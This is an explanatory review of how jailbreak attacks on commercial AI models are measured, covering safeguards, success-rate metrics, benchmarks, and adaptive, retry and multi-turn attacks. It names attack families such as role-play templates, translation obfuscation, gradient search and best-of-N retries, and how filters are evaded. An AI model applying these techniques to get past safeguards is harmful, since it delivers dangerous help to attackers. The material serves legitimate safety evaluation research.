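# Evaluating jailbreak attacks on commercial AI models: deployed safeguards, text and image attacks, and realistic attackers

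## Jailbreaks, deployed safeguards and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its provider has tried to prevent, such as working malware or laboratory advice useful for building a weapon. Large commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell closed models. Customers use these models through an app or a programming interface (API) and cannot inspect their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the filters around them. Researchers attack these products to learn which jailbreaks work and how well the safeguards prevent them. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack succeeds.

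On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and restored Fable 5 on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Nobody disputed that the bypass worked, but it was unclear how much it helped an attacker, which a success rate alone does not measure.

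### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Providers define jailbreaks differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines them as adversarial prompts designed to bypass the model's refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. Anthropic's definition covers techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, including filters outside the model. A prompt that gets past the refusal training but triggers a filter fits OpenAI's definition better than Anthropic's. This difference came up when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he called a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance.

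Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep using the first term when they mean the second. By Willison's definitions, prompt injection joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt that an application's developer wrote, while jailbreaking targets the safety measures in the model itself. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the model reads them while working for a user. The user is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The categories overlap because planted text can itself use jailbreak techniques, as the programming tutorial site Real Python points out.

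### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a commercial model for help breaking into a computer network. The live product has several protections meant to keep users from getting harmful help, together called deployed safeguards.

Safeguards start with the user's account. Access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity users depends on identity verification, account security and monitoring, The Next Web reported. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved partners, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the system has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to what looks like the same product and get different answers.

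The next safeguard is the input filter, typically a classifier, which is a separate AI system that decides whether a request may go through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes checks on every user request and on everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so content that the user never typed can trigger a block. After a block in Anthropic's apps, an older and less capable Claude model usually answers in Fable 5's place, so a block doesn't always end in a refusal.

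If the request gets through, the model may still decline it, because its provider trained it to. If the model starts to answer, further checks run as it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal signals and can stop an unsafe answer partway. OpenAI put them on two of the three models in that family, Sol and Terra. It also uses an output filter, which scans certain conversations and blocks outputs that cross OpenAI's safety boundaries.

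A provider can keep checking for jailbreaks after the model has answered, and a user whose jailbreak worked may later lose their account. Anthropic retains all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are spread across many requests. In a safeguards plan, it also describes offline classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts and are more powerful than the real-time ones. OpenAI has automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, and it lists enforcement against individual actors among its safeguards.

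Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the middle of this path as a formula. For a prompt P,

$$\text{Filter}\big(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P))\big)$$

The inner filter acts on the prompt, LLM is the language model with its trained refusals, and the outer filter acts on the output. Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if it passes both filters and the final response is harmful. The formula leaves out the account checks and the later review, and a short experiment will usually miss them too.

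### What an outside tester can observe

How much a tester outside the company can learn from a response depends on the product. Anthropic's API is fairly informative. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists three kinds of refusal that look different from outside. If a classifier intervenes, the response carries a machine-readable "refusal" marker. If the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. If the model itself declines, the tester gets ordinary text.

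Even so, a tester can learn only a little about which safeguard stopped a request. The refusal marker usually includes a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, but this does not identify the particular check that fired, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* notes that the field can be empty. A block before any output suggests that the input triggered it. A block partway through an answer suggests that something in the output did, but does not show which monitor caught it. A refusal in plain text shows that the model declined, but not whether it would have declined for a different account. In an app, the user may see only a notice.

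A provider may block a request without recognising it as an attack. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Testers therefore count some blocks as successful defences even though the classifier would also have blocked an innocent question on the same subject.

A switch from one model to another is easier to miss. In Anthropic's apps, once a conversation moves from Fable 5 to an older model, it stays there until the user switches back. On the API, a customer has to turn this fallback on, and after a switch the system can send later turns straight to the substitute for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, and a tester who does not record that name may publish a success rate for Fable 5 that partly describes another model.

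Providers can also add safeguards that users cannot see. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that limited its effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), though Willison described it as "tucked away" there. After complaints, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. A tester who triggered it before then would have recorded a weak answer without being able to tell whether the safeguard or the model's own limitations had caused it.

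Safeguards also change between tests, so a success rate measured on a live product should be reported with the date of the test. Within about two weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

A company can more easily test the parts of its own system separately. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak evaluations on the model alone, without its production safeguards, and states that these evaluations measure one layer of the system. An outside tester measures the live system and usually cannot test the model and its safeguards separately.

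### The attacker

Every test assumes some attacker, even if the assumption is unstated, and a threat model is a written statement of that assumption. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model for jailbreaking by the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. For a commercial product, it helps to split those conditions into access, feedback, budget and skill.

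An attacker may want an answer to one dangerous question, or may have the much larger goal of finding a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Access covers the type of account, the choice of app or API, and anything the attacker knows about the system's internals. Attackers often know almost nothing about a closed model's internals, but they can develop a method on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

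Feedback is whatever the system returns after a failed attempt. An attacker learns more from being told that a cybersecurity classifier stopped the request than from a bare apology, so refusal details that help honest testers can also help attackers.

An attacker's budget covers attempts, conversation turns, computing power, money and time, and also accounts if the provider closes them. One attacker may paste in a single prompt from a forum, while OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Providers can make failed attempts more expensive. Anthropic bills for refusals in some categories, including biology, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

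Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks separates an attacker's expertise in the harmful subject, such as hacking, from expertise in handling language models. A capable hacker may be bad at jailbreaking. The reverse is at least as common a worry, because a skilled jailbreaker with no training in biology may be unable to tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one.

Testers also have to decide whether the attack may change during the test. A static attack is fixed before the test starts, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. OpenAI used both on Astra. Its static test used prompts that attacker models had written to break GPT models, half of them from an attacker that had played no part in producing Astra's training data. In its adaptive test, automated attackers probed the model over several turns and adjusted their strategy based on its answers.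 Static scores are easy to compare because every model gets the same prompts. However, the comparison favours the newer model when the prompts were built to beat older ones, and OpenAI warns that this partly explains the low scores of its earlier models.

### The attack success rate

Once the attack has run, someone or something has to decide which responses count as successes. This is the judge: a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another AI model following a rubric. The judge looks at the request and the response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. With n scored items,

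$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

where P is the harmful request, R the response and J the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that J only stands in for the criterion people care about, such as whether the response really breaks the provider's policy, and a judge that errs more often on one model than on another can create a difference between them that does not exist.

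The formula does not define what counts as an item. For example, an invented log might record five harmful requests with four attempts at each, where 1 marks a success.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the ASR per attempt is 25%. Three of the five requests had at least one successful attempt, so the ASR per request is 60%. This is best-of-k scoring with k = 4. A tester who had stopped after the first column would report 20%. All three figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them as the "attack success rate".

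Knowing one rate does not let a reader work out the other. Five successes in this table could fall on as few as two requests or on all five, so a per-attempt rate of 25% is compatible with a per-request rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 1% and k at 392, this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had used it. That study compared two attacks on an open model, Llama 2, and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It counted its own method as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses succeeded, but scored only one response per request for the rival. The gap may still reflect a real advantage, but comparing these two rates doesn't establish that.

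It is also doubtful that attempts on a live product are independent, because earlier failures may change the odds of the next attempt by flagging the account, moving the conversation to another model or getting the user banned. The formula is safest for a model without deployed safeguards that the tester samples afresh each time. For a deployed system, the tester has to run the repeated attempts and count how many succeed.

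OpenAI reports its adaptive tests as a pass rate, where Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help on all n attempts in the attacker's budget. One minus this pass rate is a best-of-n attack success rate. This rate cannot fall as n grows, so it means little without the value of n.

These choices lead to three views of what a good test measures. The first is that a test should compare attacks, using the same requests, judge, target and attempt budget for each, so that a difference in ASR reflects the attacks. The second is that a test should try the defence against an attacker who adapts and retries as a determined person would, even if no two runs are then quite alike. The third is that nearly any system will break eventually, so a test should measure the time, money and skill it takes to find a jailbreak. Supporters of these views disagree about whether to include the provider's filters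 in the test, what counts as success and how serious a given success is. The same disagreements affect whether text or image attacks look stronger, how to report an image attack's best result when the tester tried several resolutions, and which attacker to assume.

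## The case for comparing attacks under fixed conditions

Suppose a paper reports that its new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. The new attack might be better, or it might have been tested with easier requests, a weaker model, a more lenient judge or more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that measures two-year survival on the new drug but three-year survival on the old one. Such a trial wouldn't show that the new drug is better, and they find equivalent comparisons in well-cited jailbreak papers.

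Supporters of standard tests therefore refuse to rank two attacks unless their test conditions match. This matters most when the person running the comparison also invented one of the attacks. Inventors know their own method well and may give it more attempts than its rivals, so it can come out ahead even if they are honest. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a simple fix for the lopsided Llama 2 comparison described earlier. The rival's search had already gone through 500 candidate prompts for each request, so the study could have scored it on the best of 392 of them, the number of tries its own method had.

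### Shared benchmarks

*HarmBench* (2024) was one of two benchmarks that year that tried to set common conditions for comparing attacks. It aimed for breadth, comparability and robust metrics, and launched with results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a response to fragmented and inconsistent testing. HarmBench sorts requests by subject and form, so testers can count plain questions separately from requests that come with a context, involve copyrighted text or include an image.

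*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) complained that earlier papers calculated costs and success rates in incomparable ways, and that many withheld their prompts. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which expose a defence that refuses everything. A public leaderboard lists the number of queries each attack used. Against the same model and filter, one attack averaged 25 queries and another averaged 12.8 million.

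Chao and colleagues chose their judge by comparing six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. A program that searches for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the responses they considered acceptable. Much of an attack's measured success could therefore come from such a judge's errors. Two large language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, each agreed with the experts about 90% of the time, and HarmBench's own judge 78%. The 2026 review still describes the agreement of HarmBench's judge as comparable to GPT-4's, which this comparison does not support. However, a third of the examples were harmless ones chosen to resemble harmful ones, and these may have been especially hard for HarmBench's judge.

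### Restricting attacks to natural text

A benchmark can give every attack the same requests and still let one attack submit gibberish while another writes fluent English. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) proposed a threat model that rules out gibberish by counting an attack only if its prompt could plausibly occur in ordinary text.

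They measure plausibility with an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short runs of tokens (words or pieces of words) occur in a large body of text, in this case a trillion tokens. If N is 2, the table counts pairs. The probability that one token follows another is then roughly the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times its first token occurs. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single score for a stretch of n tokens:

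$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as if each token were a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Suppose nine of ten tokens each have a probability of 1 in 50 and the tenth has a probability of 1 in 50 million. The perplexity is then about 200. If the same unlikely token sits among 99 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only about 57. A score therefore depends heavily on how much text it averages over.

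Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary prompts pass. They then adapted existing attacks to work within it and compared the results.

Perplexity filters can also score prompts with a neural language model, but then the score depends on which model the tester picks, and it is hard to explain why a particular prompt scored high. An N-gram score does not depend on any chatbot, and a reader can trace a high score to the exact tokens responsible and look up how rare they are. But counts of short runs of tokens are a crude model of language, so a prompt can pass without making much sense.

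The threat model originally also limited computation. An early version presented at a 2024 workshop, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set a budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The latest version, from May 2025, reports the FLOPs each attack used but no longer enforces a formal cap. Readers can apply their own cutoff, but the success rates are no longer measured under the same computation limit.

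The tests used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products. A random-search attack, which tries many small changes to a prompt and keeps the promising ones, averaged 89% without the filter and 82% once Boreiko and colleagues had adapted it to the filter. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after seeing the target's answers, got 13% both times. Without the adaptation, random search would have ranked below PAIR, because the original version scored zero with the filter on.

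The workshop version reported that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed a 40% success rate against safety-tuned models, and concluded that chat models were less prone to attack than people had believed. The later result makes that conclusion look premature, although the two versions may not average over the same models. A low success rate under fixed rules can mean only that nobody has yet worked hard enough on an attack that fits the rules.

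Another problem is that real attackers don't have to write natural text. If a provider doesn't run this filter, gibberish that gets past its actual safeguards works as well as prose. The best argument for the restriction is that a provider could add such a filter cheaply, so an attack that the filter stops completely may not remain a threat for long. But the filter would also block about one in every thousand ordinary prompts, which a provider may not accept. Reporting only the filtered result would therefore be odd, since the unfiltered one may be closer to what an attacker faces today.

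### Seventeen attacks and eight defences

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL, compared 17 attacks on nine models, the newest of them DeepSeek-V3 from 2024. They sorted the attacks into six families by how each one gets its prompt:

- Human-written attacks use prompts that people have shared online.
- Obfuscation attacks disguise the request, for example by translating it.
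- Heuristic attacks search for variations, usually starting from a human-written prompt.
- Feedback attacks revise the prompt using signals from the target.
- Fine-tuning attacks train a separate model to write prompts.
- Generation-parameter attacks leave the question alone and change how the model samples its answer.

Chu and colleagues tested every attack on the same 160 forbidden questions, ten in each of 16 categories based on five providers' usage policies. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. They then repeated the test with eight add-on defences, separately and together. The table gives average success rates for seven of the attacks. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta meant to detect jailbreak prompts.

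| Attack | Family | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Heuristic | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Feedback | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | Feedback | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | Obfuscation | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| AIM | Human-written | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Feedback | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Zulu translation | Obfuscation | 30% | 4% | 29% | 4% |

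Random search was the best of the 17 attacks without added defences and useless against the full set. With the defences in place, DrAttack, which rewords the request in harmless-looking terms, rose from sixth place to first. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from a few human-written prompts resemble one another, so a classifier can learn to spot them. They advise researchers to give heuristic attacks lower priority. Boreiko and colleagues raised the success rate of the same random-search method from zero to 82% by adapting it to a filter, which is a reason to be careful with that advice.

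The two studies also report different results for perplexity filters. Boreiko and colleagues' filter stopped the original random-search attack completely, while the one in this table had no effect on it. This may be because the filters average over different amounts of text, since Chu and colleagues found that heuristic attacks produce relatively long prompts. Whatever the reason, "with a perplexity filter" is not a full description of a test. The Zulu result shows another difficulty, because a provider with Zulu-speaking customers could hardly use a filter that treats their language as an attack.

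Even in this study, conditions were not quite equal. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so Chu and colleagues could run it on only five of the nine models. TAP, which like PAIR uses a language model to revise the prompt, beats GCG by eight points in the table, but the two attacks average 57% each on the five models where both were run. The attacks also had different budgets. Most iterative attacks could revise a prompt up to 50 times per question and GCG had 500 optimisation steps, while a fixed template such as AIM involved no revision.

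Public attacks also become less effective as providers learn to block them. AIM, a role-play prompt from a public website, succeeded on 99% of questions for GPT-3.5 and on none for Llama 3. Across all the attacks, the average success rate on Llama 3 was 29%, lower than the 39% that Chu and colleagues got by asking the questions directly. The model had probably learned to refuse familiar jailbreak wording, even around a question it would otherwise have answered. Boreiko and colleagues expect providers to block ready-made templates.

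Chao and colleagues published the prompts from their standard test partly so that developers could train models to resist them. That is useful for safety, but it weakens the test. If a developer trains a new model on the prompts, a lower score may show only that the model has learned to resist those particular prompts.

### When two success rates are comparable

The PAIR attack succeeded 13% of the time in Boreiko and colleagues' study and 64% of the time in Chu and colleagues'. Both figures can be right because the studies used different models and tests. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make comparing success rates meaningful.

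They call one condition conceptual coherence. A measured success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the threat model and on how the tester combines repeated attempts. Two rates are coherent if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate. If one rate describes a single try and the other describes the best of many, a larger sample won't make them comparable.

Chu and colleagues' study has this problem: its no-attack baseline used one response per question, while many attacks had dozens of attempts. Working from an earlier version of the study, Chouldechova and colleagues put the plain questions to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the questions succeeded at least once, compared with 88% for the best attack. Their judge was not identical to the original, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of that attack's apparent advantage over plain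 asking may have come from the extra attempts.

Comparing success rates across topics can be incoherent too. The rate may be higher for adult content than for hate speech only because the adult-content questions were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the probability it stands for. The choice of test requests can prevent this. In Chu and colleagues' study, 42% of the questions succeeded on average with no attack. The rate was 3% for illegal activities but 86% for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political questions with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly acceptable in two. Several of the questions asked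 only whether the model could do something and didn't ask it to do it.

Chu and colleagues did have two people check every question. They suggest that providers put less effort into categories that seem less harmful, which may be part of the explanation. But a model that answers an acceptable question has not been jailbroken, so a high score on such questions is not evidence that the attack works. Answers to acceptable questions probably also account for some of PAIR's 64%.

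Validity can also fail because of the judge, even when everything else is identical. Let α be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model A, the judge identifies 76% of the successes and mislabels 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Model B therefore looks 14 points less safe, although the two models are equally vulnerable.

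In the 2024 paper that introduced the random-search attack, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable. Using the same judge for both models does not solve this, because either judge may make more errors on one model's responses than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, and correct for them where they differ.

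### How supporters of benchmarks reply

Supporters can accept most of this and argue for better standard tests. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. Their framework also measures cost, stability and how well an attack transfers between models. They used it to test 13 attacks and 5 defences on models as recent as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3, both from 2025, and report that the extra measures often contradict conclusions drawn from success rates.

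New measures also need checking. Xu and colleagues define stability by how little an attack's success rate varies across requests, so an attack that always fails counts as perfectly stable.

Chao and colleagues intend their collection to grow as researchers submit new attacks and defences, which is their reply to the complaint that published attacks become outdated. These additions keep the benchmark useful for finding current weaknesses. They help less with comparisons over time, because an attack submitted in 2024 and one submitted later may have been tested on different models.

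Their most important reply is that fixed conditions do not require fixed attacks. JailbreakBench standardises the requests and the scoring but lets attackers adapt their methods to each defence. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but a shared definition of the term. Similarly, two attacks can use different prompts and still be comparable if success and the budget are defined the same way for both.

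Chao and colleagues also say that a proper test of a defence needs attacks designed for it. Prompts developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker could succeed.

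## The case for testing against an attacker who adapts and retries

A lower bound is least informative when it is low. If a fixed set of prompts breaks a model on 60% of requests, the model is at least that weak. If the set breaks it on only 2%, the model may be strong, or its developer may have trained it on similar prompts. Researchers with a background in computer security therefore want to know how a defence does against the best attack that the threat model allows:

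$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a)$$

Here A contains every attack available to someone with the stated access, feedback and budget. Nobody can try them all, so a test gives a lower bound on this maximum. But a tester who looks for weak points in a particular defence will usually get closer to the maximum than one who reuses old prompts.

Security researchers also usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention from nineteenth-century cryptography. The defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can study it before choosing what to do.

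An attacker can use a budget to adapt an attack or to retry it unchanged in the hope of a different answer. Many attacks do both, but the evidence on each is different.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adjusted it to that defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

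The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks. In the same setting, an attack that searched for weaknesses succeeded 96% of the time.

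This is strong evidence that fixed prompts can make a weak defence look good. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because 10 of the 12 tests were about prompt injection. The two defences that Nasr and colleagues tested against jailbreaks did no better than the others, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%. The researchers also tested each defence on its own, whereas a commercial model usually has several safeguards.

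The automated attackers had some advantages that a real customer might not have. When they attacked filters, they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which makes it much easier to tell whether a change has helped. The human participants had only limited information and feedback, but they still broke every defence they tried. In a subset of scenarios attempted by both, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The human figure is for all participants together, so one person working alone might not have matched it. Still, a failed automated search is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

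### How success grows with retries

It is tempting to use the best-of-k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to convert published single-try rates into best-of-k rates. That usually gives the wrong answer. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, report that one of their attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 15.1% of requests with one try and 40.9% with five. The formula predicts

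$$1-(1-0.151)^5 \approx 56\%$$

The formula's estimate is about 15 points too high because it assumes that every request is equally hard. If half of the requests never broke and the other half broke on 30% of tries, one try would break 15% of all requests. Five tries would break 83% of the vulnerable half, or about 42% of the total, which is close to the published figure. That split is invented and many others would fit as well, but in all of them the easy requests break early and the later tries mostly go to requests that are unlikely to break.

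Chance could explain a single shortfall of this size. However, Azulay and colleagues tested this attack and a closely related one on six models, and in all 12 cases the five-try rate is lower than the formula predicts.

The formula does seem to work for one request at a time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at data in which researchers had attacked each of 159 requests thousands of times. The results for each request followed the formula closely, but the average over all requests rose much more slowly.

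The same average success rate can leave very different shares of requests unbroken after retries. If every request has a 50% chance of breaking on each try, only 0.2% of requests remain unbroken after nine tries. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100% across requests, the average is still 50%, but 1/(k + 1) of requests remain unbroken after k tries, which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99.

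The data came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack submits random variations of a request until one of them gets a harmful answer. It retries but does not adapt, since later variations don't depend on earlier answers. Hughes and colleagues found that for many models the success rate after N tries roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

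The constants a and b depend on the model and the type of input. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text version of the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. A power law through those two points would reach 90% at about 220,000 tries.

Hughes and colleagues used the law to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 tries from only the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts tended to underestimate the success rate for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

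Schaeffer and colleagues showed mathematically that a power law appears when enough requests have a very small chance of succeeding on any one try. The small open model Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, since every request succeeded within the budget, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

More recent theory gives further reasons not to extrapolate too far. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives power-law progress when the push towards unsafe answers is weak and much faster, exponential progress when it is strong. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) predicts that success does not follow a clean power law. The 2024 law seems reasonable for rough forecasts up to about ten times the number of tries already made, the range that Hughes and colleagues checked.

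Testing each harmful request only once can miss answers that an attacker could get by repeating it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try, but when they repeated each request 100 times, half got at least one answer that a language-model judge scored as harmful.

The same experiment shows that retries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. With a cruder judge that only looks for refusal phrases, the success rate after 100 tries was 100%, but some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the question. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and a model gives 100 harmless responses to each request, the judge will still report a success on about 63% of requests. A judge that is good enough for single tries may therefore be useless for a hundred.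 To deal with this, Hughes and colleagues had people review every response that their automatic judge flagged.

Retrying also seems weaker than adapting, at least against some defences. Circuit Breakers is a training method meant to stop a model partway through a harmful answer. Against models trained this way, Hughes and colleagues' retrying attack succeeded on 52% of requests after 10,000 tries, while Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded on 100%. Both tests used requests from HarmBench, but they may have differed in other ways.

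### Fifteen closed models in conversation

Most jailbreak benchmarks send one prompt and judge one response. In a multi-turn test, the attacker keeps talking after a refusal and can rephrase the request, break it into smaller parts or build up to it gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test on 15 closed models for Cisco. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers believe models are unsafe without them. But the study is large, with 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

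The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

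The two tests rank the models very differently. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are almost tied on single prompts, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite is the most robust of the 15 models and Grok is the least robust. GPT-5.4 is among the best on single prompts but comes tenth in conversation, behind its own smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that single-turn scores describe scenarios that attackers don't use.

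The Amazon results are harder to explain, because attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than in one. An attacker who may use several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns should never make a model safer. If the multi-turn attackers had started with the prompts that worked best in the single-turn test, they could hardly have succeeded less often. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang chose some of the single-turn prompts because they were known to succeed often, and the two tests also sorted their requests into different categories.

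This makes it hard to tell how much of any gap in the table comes from conversation itself. A buyer who looked only at multi-turn scores would choose Nova 2 Lite, although about a third of the single prompts got through. On the security view, the higher of a model's two scores better indicates its weakness, because a real attacker can choose either approach.

Grok 4.1 Fast can run with or without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Conley and Chang also found that turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. A published score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would mean little unless it stated this setting. A company that built a product on the model could also make it considerably less safe by turning reasoning off, perhaps just to save money, without telling its users.

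Smaller differences between models in the study are not very informative. Seven models have multi-turn rates between 11% and 16%, where the margin of error is around three points, given an average of about 470 attacks per model. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the attacks came in groups of about five per conversation. Conley and Chang also relied on success labels from Cisco's existing testing process and did not rejudge the responses. They tested the models without the filters a finished product might add, and all of these models now have successors.

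### Three Claude models under automated attack

A 2026 red-team study (a test in which people or programs play the attacker) covers newer models. Automated attackers tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. They used four families of attack: PAIR, TAP, static obfuscation and one-shot persuasion. TAP is a tree search that tries several rewrites of a request and develops the promising ones. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once as a persuasive appeal, without using feedback.

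Only tree search and one-shot persuasion ran in full against all three models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. An attempt is one method applied to one request, so a tree-search attempt can include up to three rounds of revision.

| Model | Tree search | One-shot persuasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

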